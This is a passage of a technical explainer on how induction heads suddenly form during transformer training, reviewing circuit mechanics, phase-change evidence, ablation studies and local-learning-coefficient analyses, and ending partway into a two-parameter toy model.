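# The sudden formation of induction heads in transformer training

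## The circuit and three readings of its sudden appearance

An induction head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network used in current language models, that continues patterns from earlier in the text. If A was followed by B and then A appears again, the induction head finds the earlier A and copies what came after it, making B more likely as the next output. This works on invented names and random strings as well as on ordinary phrases. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) identified and named the component in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which studied very small networks. Three months later, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) reported in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads appear abruptly early in training in language models of every size they examined, except single-layer models.

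An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, and together they make up the induction circuit. This does not settle what training was doing before the ability appeared. Training may have already built most of the circuit and then added a missing piece, built all the pieces together, or adapted existing components to a new use. Telling these possibilities apart requires a fairly exact picture of the circuit.

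### Tokens, loss and gradient descent

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in the models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed). At every position it outputs one number, a logit, for each entry in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The next-token loss at a position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual next token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. A loss curve plots this loss, averaged over many positions, as training goes on.

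Gradient descent trains the network by changing its weights, which are adjustable numbers. For each batch of text, it calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Because the steps are small, a sudden gain in ability has to come from the way many small changes combine. The gradient for each weight also depends on the other weights. If no later part of the network uses a component's output, the gradient for that component is zero, even if the component would be useful in a finished circuit.

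A model can lower its loss in two broad ways. In-weights learning stores associations from the training data in the weights, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". In-context learning uses information in the input to improve predictions, without changing the weights. Only in-context learning can help predict a surname that a novelist made up on page one and uses again on page two. Induction heads are a mechanism for in-context learning.

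A plateau is a stretch of training in which the loss barely falls. Olsson and colleagues used "phase change" to mean the short stretch in which the loss drops and the induction circuit appears. The term is an analogy to melting ice and doesn't mean that the physics of ice applies to networks.

### What an attention head does

A transformer keeps a running vector for each token position, called the residual stream. The vector starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it, and after the last layer an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into logits. In the small models of Elhage and colleagues, the stream typically has 768 dimensions, while each attention head reads from and writes to subspaces of 64 dimensions. Heads can therefore use separate subspaces without interfering with one another. What a head writes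 stays available to every later layer unless one of them deletes it.

Most transformers alternate two types of layer. An MLP layer (a small conventional neural network) processes each position by itself. An attention layer moves information between positions and consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. Elhage and colleagues left the MLP layers out of their models so that they could study the heads alone. This is a very dramatic simplification, as they acknowledged, because MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

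A head multiplies the residual vector $x_i$ at position $i$ by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. To decide how much position $i$ should take from an earlier position $j$, the head computes the dot product of $q_i$ and $k_j$, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. Softmax turns these scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. The head then adds the following to the residual stream at position $i$:

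$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

The four matrices act in pairs. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$ determines where the head attends, and Elhage and colleagues call this the query-key circuit. The product $W_O W_V$, the output-value circuit, determines how attending to a token affects the output. In an induction head, the query-key circuit does the matching and the output-value circuit does the copying. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment that runs the model twice. The first run records where every head attends, and the second holds those attention patterns fixed. In the second run, the logits of an attention-only model are a linear function of the tokens, so all the conditional behaviour is in the attention patterns.

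A head can therefore copy well but attend to the wrong places, or attend correctly but copy nothing. Such partly formed heads matter when interpreting the sudden appearance of the whole circuit.

### The circuit, position by position

Take the five-token input A B C D A. The model should now predict B.

In the earlier layer, the previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it, and its output-value side writes that token's identity into the current position's residual stream. At position 2, the stream held only "this is B". It now also holds "the token before this was A", in a different subspace. The head does this at every position, whether or not the information is ever useful.

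| Position | Token | Written there by the previous-token head | Fit with the query at position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing (no earlier token) | poor |
| 2 | B | A | good |
| 3 | C | B | poor |
| 4 | D | C | poor |
| 5 | A | D | poor |

In the later layer, the induction head forms its query at position 5 from that position's own token, A. It forms its keys from what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at position 2 encodes A rather than B. The query matches the key only at position 2 in this input, so the head attends there. This is the match operation, which finds B by the token that precedes it.

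The copy operation uses the value at position 2, which comes from the identity of the token there, B. The output matrix writes this value into position 5 in a form that the unembedding turns into a higher logit for B. If B is the next token, the process repeats one position later. The query now comes from B and matches the key at position 3, so the head copies C. A circuit that matches one token at a time can therefore reproduce whole passages. When the current token has not occurred before, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to a marker at the start of the text and contribute almost nothing.

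The minimal version of the circuit fits in two expressions. Write $e(t)$ for the embedding of token $t$, and let the superscript "prev" mark the previous-token head's matrices and "ind" the induction head's. The score that decides whether position $i$ attends to position $j$ is

$$e(t_i)^\top \; W_Q^{\text{ind}\,\top} W_K^{\text{ind}} \; W_O^{\text{prev}} W_V^{\text{prev}} \; e(t_{j-1})$$

and the effect on the logits of attending to $j$ is $W_U W_O^{\text{ind}} W_V^{\text{ind}} e(t_j)$, where $W_U$ is the unembedding. The score compares the current token with the token at $j-1$, and the output concerns the token at $j$. The score is also a product of matrices from two different heads. If the previous-token head writes nothing, the score is zero for any setting of the induction head's own weights. The same holds if it writes into a subspace that the induction head's key matrix does not read.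 Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, make this agreement between layers the centre of their account: a shared subspace aligns the early layer with the later one and lets them work as a unit.

Elhage and colleagues checked this description against the weights. A matrix that maps tokens to themselves tends to have positive eigenvalues, which roughly means that there are groups of tokens whose members raise one another's scores. In their two-layer model, every induction head had strongly positive eigenvalues for both the matching matrix and the copying matrix. They had chosen these heads for their strong interaction with the previous-token head, but the check was not circular, because a strong interaction could as easily have been negative. They warn that positive eigenvalues are an imperfect test of copying, since some matrices have them and still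 lower the logits of certain tokens that they should raise.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used a different method in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. He and his colleagues trained their own two-layer models, replaced a head's attention with an idealised version, and measured how much of the increase in loss from removing the head this recovered. For the previous-token head, attending only to the preceding token recovered 99%. For the induction head, a rule that attends only to exact matches (or to the first token) recovered about 65%, and extending the rule to cover matches of two tokens in a row recovered a further 10%. This suggests that the previous-token head does little besides attend to the preceding token, while the induction head does a fair amount beyond the standard induction operation.

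A later correction to Elhage and colleagues' paper also suggests that the circuit can involve more than two heads. Their diagram of which heads interact contained a software error, and the corrected version showed that two of the induction heads also draw on an earlier head that attends to the last several tokens. The forum post *Some common confusion about induction heads*, based on six months of research at Redwood, describes the two-head circuit as the minimal way to build an induction head, but leaves open whether that account is mostly true with details missing or only a small part of the story. This limits studies of how the circuit forms, because the "last part" to arrive may be the last part of the minimal circuit in a network that has more parts.

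### Why one layer is not enough

Elhage and colleagues call it composition when a head uses an earlier head's output to form its query, key or value. Query and key composition change where the later head attends. Value composition chains two movements of information into one longer movement, and it had little effect in their two-layer model. The standard induction circuit uses key composition.

Heads in the same layer run in parallel and cannot read one another's output. In a one-layer model, then, every attention score depends on two tokens only, the one at the current position and the one at the position under consideration. An induction head needs a score that depends on the token before the one it attends to, and no setting of the weights in an ordinary one-layer model makes that token available. Olsson and colleagues tested this diagnosis by changing the architecture. They let each head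 blend the key at every position with the key of the position before:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a trainable number for each head, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. These "smeared keys" build in the shift by one position, and with them one-layer models went through the phase change. Ordinary one-layer models never do, specifically because they lack access to the preceding token.

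One-layer models have a cruder substitute. Elhage and colleagues show that these models amount to a table of word pairs plus a set of "skip-trigrams", rules of the form "if A occurred somewhere earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely". Most of these rules copy an earlier token, so C is the same as A, but only where general statistics make C a plausible successor of B. By the eigenvalue test, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model were significantly copying. Each head stores its rules in two separate halves, which leads to characteristic errors. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. An induction head relies only on what followed the current token earlier in the input, rather than on learned statistics about which tokens can plausibly follow each other.

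One-layer models offer a hint about how the circuit forms. They have no induction circuit, yet most of their heads copy, so copying is useful without a match operation. A few heads attend mainly by position, and one that Elhage and colleagues show attends either to the current token or to the one before. Copying and attending to the previous token, two ingredients of the circuit, can therefore be useful on their own. No comparable use for the match operation is known from these models.

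Transformers can build the circuit in more than one way. In GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a "pointer-arithmetic" mechanism. GPT-2 adds a code for each position to the residual stream, so heads can copy positions. In the sequence A B … A, an early head at the second A attends to the first A and copies its position code. The induction head then uses that code in its query, shifted forward by one, and so attends to B. The token comparison now comes before the shift rather than after it, and the network needs no previous-token head. The models that Elhage and Olsson trained could not do this because they supply position only inside the queries and keys, and models with the popular rotary position scheme have the same restriction. The parts a network has to acquire therefore depend on its architecture, and a finding about the previous-token head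 may not apply to a model that uses pointer arithmetic.

### A behavioural test on random tokens

Identifying a circuit from the weights is practical in a two-layer model without MLP layers but very hard in a large model. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined induction heads by their behaviour. They give the model a sequence of random tokens and then repeat it. Knowledge of ordinary language doesn't help with such input, so about the only way to predict the second copy is to look back at the first.

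A head counts as an induction head if it scores high on both prefix matching and copying. The prefix-matching score is the average share of the head's attention that goes to the token after the earlier occurrence of the current token. The copying score measures how much the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. The scores form a continuum, but a clear group of heads scores far above chance.

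A head's prefix-matching and copying scores can differ widely. Olsson and colleagues report scores for three heads in a model with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. The first mostly copies text literally and scores 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying. The second aligns sentences with their translations and scores 0.85 and 0.20. The third finds earlier lines built on the same template, such as a month followed by an animal, and scores 0.94 and 0.69. Their larger models also contain a few heads with good prefix matching and a negative copying score, which find the right token and then make it less likely. Matching and copying are therefore separable in trained networks, so it is at least possible that models learn them at different times.

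The test has made it easy to look for induction heads in models whose circuits nobody has analyzed. Tom Lieberum applied it to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and found candidates mostly from the middle layers upward, as he reports in another comment published with the paper. Saanum (2025) finds that induction heads in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B differ when a token has had several successors. Some favor the most recent successor and others the first, and some also depend on what preceded the token. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes a related but more abstract structure. It traces how models pick up an "add one to every sum" rule from examples in the prompt, and finds several heads in parallel that each contribute part of the added one.

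The test doesn't show how a head gets its result or what else the head does on real text. *Some common confusion about induction heads* makes both points. A head with a complicated job on natural language may fall back on plain induction on random tokens, where there is no other structure to use. The post's example comes from a circuit that works out which of two names should end a sentence. Four of its heads rank in the top tenth on both scores, but they do two different jobs, and two of them pass their results to the other two through another set of heads.

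A head in the standard circuit cannot score well on prefix matching until the previous-token head supplies usable keys, so a sudden rise in the score may mean that the match operation has just formed, or that it was already in place and the previous-token head has just begun to supply them. The other measure that Olsson and colleagues track through training has the same ambiguity, because they scale the trace (the sum of the eigenvalues) of the matching matrix by how closely the earlier head resembles an ideal previous-token head. Determining which part formed last requires progress measures, which are quantities computed inside the model that each track one part. Two examples are how much of an early head's attention goes to the preceding token and how well a late head copies whatever it attends to.

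### Three readings of the jump

Suppose the loss in a training run plateaus and then drops sharply, with no working induction circuit before the drop and a complete one after it. Psychologists have long argued over a similar pattern in people who are stuck on a puzzle and then suddenly solve it. Gestalt psychologists such as Wolfgang Köhler held that the solver restructures the whole problem, while later critics held that the solver reaches the answer by ordinary step-by-step thinking and only the last step is conspicuous. This contrast helps sort hypotheses about networks, but human insight is not evidence for any of them.

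Let $p$, $m$ and $c$ be numbers between 0 and 1 that measure how well the previous-token head, the match operation and the copy operation work. These three parts correspond to the subcircuits that *Induction* (Demidov and Goswami, 2024) summarises from later experiments. As a rough model, let the product $pmc$ measure how well the whole circuit works.

The conjunctive completion reading holds that the model learns the parts separately and the ability appears when the last one is in place. With $p$ and $c$ at 0.9 and $m$ at 0.05, the product is 0.04. When $m$ rises to 0.9, the product reaches 0.73. On this reading, the parts develop steadily during the plateau, but the loss barely changes.

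The joint-growth reading gives more weight to the dependence among the parts. If a part is useful only inside the circuit, the gradient that improves it is proportional to the strength of the others, so none of them can get far ahead. With all three at 0.1 the product is 0.001, at 0.5 it is 0.125, and at 0.9 it is again 0.73. Here too the curve is flat and then steep, so nobody could tell from the loss alone whether the parts grew together or one was late.

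On the reorganisation reading, heads or representations that already had a function take on a different one, or an earlier way of making the same predictions is displaced, and none of the circuit's parts are new. Elhage and colleagues speculate that a couple of induction heads "outcompete" a few potential skip-trigram heads in the second layer. That would be a mild form of displacement, but they inferred it from a finished network rather than observing it during training.

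The most direct way to distinguish the readings is to measure the circuit's parts during the plateau. Under the completion reading, all but one should be close to their final strength before the jump, having reached it at different times. If the parts grow jointly, each should be weak until shortly before the jump, and then they should strengthen together. Sensitive enough measurements would still detect slow growth during the plateau, so whether an early signal supports completion depends on its size and on whether one part strengthens before the others. Reorganisation also predicts early signals, but from heads doing something else, such as a copying head that serves skip-trigrams. Measurements at the jump should then show a change in what those heads read from and write to.

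Experimenters can also supply part of the circuit ready-made, for instance by clamping, which means holding chosen internal activations at set values throughout training so that the network has to learn only the rest. If the completion reading is right, supplying the slowest part makes the jump happen earlier, when the next slowest is ready, and supplying any other part does not change the timing. Under joint growth, supplying any part speeds up learning of the others, because a strong factor enlarges the gradient on all of them, and the transition should become less abrupt as fewer parts remain to learn. The prediction under reorganisation is less definite. Supplying a part reduces the need to recruit old heads, but an entrenched earlier solution could still delay the circuit.

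Only the reorganisation reading requires old functions to change. Evidence for it would include heads that lose a measurable role as they gain the new one, or predictions that get worse while the average loss improves. A few worse predictions are weak evidence, since an entirely new induction head also makes mistakes, for example when a repeated token has a different successor the second time. Stronger evidence would be that the same head, or the same subspace of the residual stream, did something else before.

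The three readings also differ on what determines when the jump happens. If it happens when the last part of the circuit is completed, the timing depends on the slowest part, and a change in the training data or the architecture matters only if it affects that part. If the parts grow together, the timing depends on how strong they all are at the start and how often the complete circuit helps predict the training data, so a small head start for any part can shorten the plateau considerably. If the circuit has to replace an existing solution, the timing also depends on how good that solution is. A model that already predicts well by other means has little to gain from the circuit and may be slow to form it.

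Olsson and colleagues raise the possibility that the phase change may be the point at which a network learns to compose layers through the residual stream in general, with induction heads as only one of several results. Under the completion reading, this general ability would be a missing part, but it would not belong to the induction circuit, so measuring only $p$, $m$ and $c$ would not reveal it.

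More than one reading may also apply to the same transition. Copying and attention to the preceding token have uses outside the circuit, so training may produce them early and separately, as the completion reading holds. The match operation and the shared subspace it reads from have no known use outside the circuit, so they may have to develop together. The induction head itself may develop from a head that once copied by skip-trigram rules. The two-layer structure allows this mixture but does not establish it, because a network could equally build its induction head from a head that previously did nothing.

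## What changes in language models when the circuit forms

The three readings differ over what a network should look like partway through training, so this section starts with closely observed runs. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers, saving snapshots of each network during training and repeating the same measurements on every snapshot. Twenty-four of the models were small, with one to six layers. They were built with or without MLP layers and trained on either a mixture of web text, books and code or internet books alone. Six full-scale models ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion. The remaining four tested a change to the architecture.

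### A sudden gain from context

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning without picking a particular task. Their score is a model's loss at the 500th token of a passage minus its loss at the 50th, averaged over many passages. Fifty tokens are enough to establish the language and the kind of document, so the score mostly reflects how much the model gains from the more specific content that follows. A negative score means the extra context helps, and its size is the gain in nats, the unit of a loss computed with natural logarithms.

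Before the phase change, this gain is less than 0.15 nats. It then rises to about 0.4 nats in a short window and stays there for the rest of training. With a gain of 0.15 nats, the model gives the correct token about 1.16 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50 (comparing geometric means). With 0.4 nats, it gives about 1.5 times as much. One-layer models never gain much. The paper's main text puts the window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, perhaps 1 to 2% of the way through for the large models. The technical notes put it at about 1 to 3 billion tokens for the small ones.

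The prefix-matching scores of certain heads also rise abruptly in the same window. The training loss, which otherwise falls more and more slowly, falls faster for a while. This bump is the only place in training where the loss curve steepens, and in small models it is also where the curve first separates from that of a one-layer model. Because the loss is averaged over so many tokens, a change has to affect a great many predictions to be visible, so learning arithmetic, for example, would barely affect the curve.

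Olsson and colleagues also looked for the change without choosing in advance which predictions to examine. They took one token from each of 10,000 passages and recorded the loss on each token at every snapshot, so that each snapshot became a list of 10,000 numbers. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which such lists vary most, to plot each training run as a path in two dimensions. All the paths except the one-layer model's turn sharply in the same window.

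The individual predictions that changed are consistent with what the circuit does. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the model splits "The Dursleys" into four tokens. After the phase change, it predicts the last token, "leys", much better because the name has already occurred. It gets worse at the first appearance of "Mrs Potter" because "Mrs" had come before "Dursley" twice, and the model now predicts "Dursley" again. A new induction head would make the same mistake, so the worse prediction isn't a sign of reorganisation. Olsson and colleagues offer the passage only as an illustration.

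Oddly, the in-context learning score after the phase change is about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters, and it barely changes afterwards. Large models predict better at every position, but they get most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a passage, so it is already there at position 50 and cancels out of the score. Reducing the loss by another 0.4 nats is probably harder for a large model, because its loss at position 50 is already lower. A flat score therefore doesn't mean that in-context learning has stopped developing, and the mechanisms behind it could still be changing.

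### Whether the measurement creates the jump

Some sudden gains in ability result from how researchers score them, as Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts as correct only if all five are right. If the chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.03 to 0.59, with most of the increase near the end. A score that gives credit for each token would show steady progress. Their argument concerns models of different sizes, but it also applies to snapshots of one model during training.

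The objection that sudden jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring is much weaker for the induction bump. The bump is visible in the loss itself, which changes with any change in the probability of the correct token. The in-context learning score is also continuous, because it is the difference between two losses. The two token positions it compares are somewhat arbitrary, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge, so they also measured how quickly the loss falls along the whole length of a passage. Before the phase change, the loss largely stops falling around token 50, and afterwards it keeps falling. The one-layer models are perhaps the best control, because they were scored in the same way on the same kind of data and showed no jump.

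A continuous measure can still exaggerate how suddenly the network itself changes. Prefix matching is measured as a share of attention, and softmax converts scores into shares nonlinearly. Suppose a head attends to 500 positions, one of which matches the current token, and the score of that position grows steadily while the other 499 stay at zero. The match gets 4% of the attention at a score of 3, 45% at 6, and 94% at 9. The weights behind such a rise could have been changing at an even pace, so the sudden change in the model's predictions, though real, isn't evidence that the weights changed suddenly.

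The time axis can also mislead. Many plots of training use a logarithmic axis, on which each doubling of the training time takes up the same width, and this squeezes late changes together. Write $L(t)$ for the loss after $t$ tokens and let $u = \ln t$. Then

$$\frac{d^2L}{du^2} = t^2\,\frac{d^2L}{dt^2} + t\,\frac{dL}{dt}$$

While the loss is falling, the last term is negative. If the fall is also speeding up on a linear axis, the first term on the right is negative too, so the curve steepens on both axes. But a curve that flattens steadily on a linear axis can still steepen on a logarithmic one, so a bump on a linear axis is stronger evidence. The small models, with 200 evenly spaced snapshots each, show such a bump.

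The word "abrupt" needs some qualification. The small models trained on about 10 billion tokens, so a window of 2 billion tokens is a fifth of the run, or about 2,000 steps of gradient descent. The evidence for the full-scale models is much coarser, because Olsson and colleagues had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each, taken at doubling intervals. One snapshot falls at about 2.15 billion tokens, and for most of these models the next two fall at about 4.3 and 8.6 billion, so only one is inside the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The snapshots are too far apart to show whether the large models changed as sharply as the small ones, or which of two changes came first.

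A scheduled change in the training procedure might also produce a bump. Olsson and colleagues checked for this and mostly ruled it out. They lowered the weight decay (a steady pull of the weights toward zero) only at about 5 billion tokens, well after the small models had changed. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, was harder to rule out because it was still rising over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlapped with the start of the small models' window. This warm-up may have affected the timing of the bump, but it cannot be enough to cause it, because the one-layer models in the same series do not have one.

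### Smeared keys bring the jump forward

So far the heads and the gain from context have only appeared together. To go beyond that, Olsson and colleagues turned to the smeared keys described earlier, where $\sigma(\alpha)$ is the share that a position's own key keeps in the blend. With $\sigma(\alpha) = 1$ the head is an ordinary one. With $\sigma(\alpha) = 0$ the key at position $j$ comes entirely from position $j-1$, and the score that decides where an induction head attends shrinks to

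$$e(t_i)^\top \; W_Q^\top W_K \; e(t_{j-1})$$

The previous-token head's matrices have dropped out, so a single layer is enough.

One-layer models with smeared keys go through the phase change and show the gain from context that ordinary one-layer models lack. If induction heads cause that gain, smeared keys might also make it appear earlier in deeper models. A two-layer model with smeared keys did go through the phase change sooner than an otherwise identical model with ordinary keys. According to the paper's text, the transition also comes earlier in larger models, but the technical notes list smeared-key models with only one and two layers.

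All models trained on a given dataset saw the same text in the same order, so an unusual stretch of text could have set off the change in all of them at once. The two-layer smeared-key model is evidence against this, because it changed earlier on the same sequence of text.

The experiment is harder to interpret in terms of the three readings, because smeared keys do two things. They move information forward by one position, as a previous-token head does, and they remove the need for two heads to learn a shared subspace. Under the completion reading, the earlier jump implies that one of these was the slowest part. Under joint growth, supplying either should speed up the rest. The one-layer result is more informative. That model had only matching, copying and the blend to learn, and it still went through a phase change, so the late arrival of a previous-token head can't fully explain the abruptness.

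### Removing heads from small models

The most direct evidence that induction heads produce the gain comes from removing heads from trained networks. Olsson and colleagues did this more than 50,000 times across the snapshots of their small models. Each time, they set one head's output to zero and held all attention patterns fixed, as in Elhage and colleagues' two-run thought experiment.

From the start of the phase change until the end of training, removing the induction heads from the small models without MLP layers eliminated almost all of the gain from context. Removing most other heads made the gain larger because of how the score works. Many tokens can be predicted either from stored associations or from the context. When removing a head damages the stored associations, the context can contribute more at position 500, so the difference between the two positions grows.

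Because this method keeps the attention patterns fixed, it cannot show what a previous-token head contributes to the circuit. That head matters mainly because its output helps determine where the induction head attends, and the fixed patterns preserve this effect even when the head is removed. The method therefore identifies the heads that carry the predicted token to the output, but not which parts the network had to learn first.

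The evidence is weaker for models with MLP layers. An MLP layer may depend on two heads but still work tolerably when one is removed, or it may stop working properly because removing a head shifted its inputs, even if that head had no real part in the task. Heads that do similar work can also compensate for one another when only one is missing. Olsson and colleagues therefore call the result for these models suggestive. Some heads also don't fit the overall pattern. In the six-layer model with MLP layers, removing one of the induction heads changes the score in the opposite direction from removing the others. In the six-layer model without MLP layers, a head that is not an induction head develops in the second half of training, and removing it has an effect much like undoing the phase change.

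The full-scale models were not tested by removing heads. The computation this requires grows faster than model size, because larger models have more heads and each test takes longer. The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models therefore rests on correlation and on those models' resemblance to small ones. Later experiments have tested the claim further.

Olsson and colleagues take most seriously the alternative mentioned earlier, that other composed heads form at the same time. Large models have room for many such heads, which together might contribute more to the gain than induction heads do. Results from the 34 models don't rule this out. Each model was trained only once, so the results also don't show how much the timing varies by chance.

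### The order in which the heads appear

Tracking the circuit's two heads separately requires a model small enough to measure in detail. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer model with about 3 million parameters and no MLP layers on ordinary text. Throughout training, they scored each head on random sequences for both attention to the preceding token and prefix matching.

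| Training steps | What the model gets better at predicting | What changes in the heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The next token from the current token alone | No change reported |
| 900 to 6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens | Some first-layer heads attend a little more to the preceding token, and the future circuit's heads begin to share a subspace |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | No separate gain reported | Attention to the preceding token rises in the two first-layer heads that will join the circuit |
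| 8,500 to 17,000 | Late tokens, with the help of earlier context | Prefix matching rises in two second-layer heads, while the two first-layer heads go on improving |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found | No significant change found |

By step 900 the model was within 0.3 nats of the best possible prediction from word pairs. It then learned common sequences, much as a one-layer model would, before the induction circuit formed. This fits the earlier observation that the loss of deeper models separates from that of one-layer models at the bump.

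Previous-token heads came first and induction heads second, but the measurements partly guarantee this. Because prefix matching depends on keys from a previous-token head, the reverse order could not have appeared in these scores. (The paper's appendix also describes the prefix-matching score as attention to the earlier A instead of the token after it. Taken literally, that would measure something other than induction, but the simultaneous gain from context makes a slip in the description more likely.)

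The composition score is more useful here because it does not depend on attention patterns in this way. It compares the directions in which a first-layer head writes with the directions a second-layer head uses to form its keys, and it is high when the two overlap. Hoogland and colleagues found that the heads that later formed the circuit began to compose between steps 900 and 6,500, before induction was measurable in attention or predictions. The connection between the layers therefore started to form while the model was learning common sequences. But overlap alone doesn't show that the second head can match a token with an earlier copy of itself, so the match operation may still have been missing.

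This sequence doesn't fit a simple version of either completion or joint growth. Attention to the preceding token began developing first, as completion requires, and it could have helped predict common sequences before the circuit existed. But the two previous-token heads kept improving as the induction heads formed, as one would expect if each part made the other more useful. In proofs about simplified models, the order is different.

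### A measure of how complicated the network is

Hoogland and colleagues did not draw the boundaries between these stages from the head scores. They used the local learning coefficient, a measure from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that deals with models in which many different settings of the weights give the same predictions. The coefficient measures how precisely the weights have to be set for the network to keep its current loss. Consider all the settings close to the present one that raise the loss by no more than a small amount $\epsilon$, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume they fill. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume shrinks too, in the simplest case as

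$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\lambda$ is the coefficient. Halving the tolerated increase in loss divides the volume by $2^\lambda$. A low $\lambda$ means that there are many ways to change the weights without doing harm.

For example, if a model has three weights and the loss rises with the square of each weight's displacement, each weight contributes one half, so the coefficient is 3/2. If the loss does not depend on the third weight, the coefficient falls to 1. If the loss rises only with the fourth power of a weight's displacement, that weight contributes a quarter, because small errors in it barely raise the loss. The coefficient is thus roughly a count of the weights in use, with those that need less precision counting for less. It does not measure curvature, since making the loss twice as steep in every direction leaves it unchanged.

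Nobody can compute the volume exactly for a real network, so researchers estimate the coefficient. They start from a snapshot and change the weights at random, while a pull keeps them near the snapshot and the gradient moves them toward low loss. They then record how much higher the loss is, on average, than at the snapshot. A large increase means a high coefficient. Stage boundaries are the points where the curve of estimates briefly levels off.

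Between steps 6,500 and 8,500, as the previous-token heads were forming, the coefficient fell. Training may therefore also have been simplifying something, since a network that was only gaining a part would be expected to become more complicated. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between heads may be responsible but leave the cause open. The fall is only weak evidence of reorganisation, because the coefficient is for the whole network and cannot be used to tell where the change occurred.

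The stages themselves also need careful interpretation. The theory defines the coefficient at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is not at one, although the estimates are stable in practice. The stage boundaries depend on the spacing of the snapshots, the amount of smoothing and the use of logarithmic time. The pattern is more credible because five runs with different starting weights and data order all went through the same first four stages, which Olsson and colleagues could not establish with single runs. However, the five runs only showed that the curve of the coefficient recurs. The order of the heads comes from detailed measurements of one run.

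### What the heads did before they joined the circuit

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) studied that reorganisation more closely in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, using a version of the coefficient for single heads. In the same kind of two-layer model, they let only one head's weights vary and held the rest of the network fixed. They could also compute the loss on a different kind of text to see how much of a head's precision was needed for that text in particular.

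The curves for all the heads start out alike and then separate. A clustering algorithm given only the shapes of the curves sorted the heads into groups that matched their functions. Induction heads end with low values, which makes sense because their rule applies to any token. Heads that have memorized many multigrams, common combinations of tokens that need not be adjacent, end with high values. The model's two induction heads finish with nearly equal values on ordinary text but differ on computer code, and in-context learning develops at different times in the two. So even in a very small model, more than one head may form during what looks like a single jump.

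To find out what the heads had been doing earlier, Wang and colleagues computed the coefficient on text generated by a one-layer transformer. This text contains only patterns that a one-layer model can learn, so a head's value on it indicates how much the head contributes to predicting simple multigrams. Until about step 6,500, these values stayed close to those on ordinary text. After that, they declined relative to the values on ordinary text in every head. The heads that became previous-token heads and induction heads were among those with the largest relative decline. These heads were still helping to predict simple multigrams at step 8,500 but had other roles by the end of training.

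This evidence supports the reorganisation reading because the same heads had a measurable function before they took on the new one. It goes further than what Elhage and colleagues could infer from a finished network. The estimates need some caution, because Wang and colleagues cannot check them against true values in a transformer and claim only that the ranking of heads is probably right. But their account doesn't rest on the coefficient alone, since removing heads at different points in training also showed multigrams moving from the first layer to the second.

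The same study found that while the induction heads were forming, several first-layer multigram heads stopped working mainly on their own and began to pass information to multigram heads in the second layer. One second-layer head, which specializes in closing brackets, comes to depend on the first-layer heads for nested brackets, and cutting off only what they send to it raises the loss. The composition scores between the two groups rise together, during the same stage as prefix matching. So at least one other two-layer circuit forms alongside the induction circuit, as Olsson and colleagues had suspected, but nobody has measured how much it adds to the gain from context.

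These observations do not show whether the earlier function helped the circuit form. A head that already attended to useful earlier tokens might need only a small change to join the circuit. But in a network with so few heads, almost any head that joined would have been predicting something beforehand, and training may simply have had to undo that earlier function.

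## Why parts that multiply one another are learned suddenly

The training runs described so far show roughly when each head appears, but not why the loss stays flat and then drops. A model with only two adjustable numbers offers one explanation. It has no tokens or attention, and keeps only the feature behind the rough measure $pmc$, which is that a circuit's strength is a product, so the effect of improving one part depends on how strong the others are.

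### Two numbers with a product of one

Suppose that the model's output is $ab$, the target is 1, and the loss is half the squared error:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - ab)^2$$

Gradient descent with very small steps and a learning rate of 1 changes the two factors at these rates:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(1 - ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(1 - ab)$$

Each factor changes at a rate proportional to the remaining error, $1 - ab$, multiplied by the other factor. If $b$ is 0.01, $a$ learns at about a hundredth of the speed it would have if $b$ were 1 and the error were the same. If both factors are exactly zero, neither ever changes.

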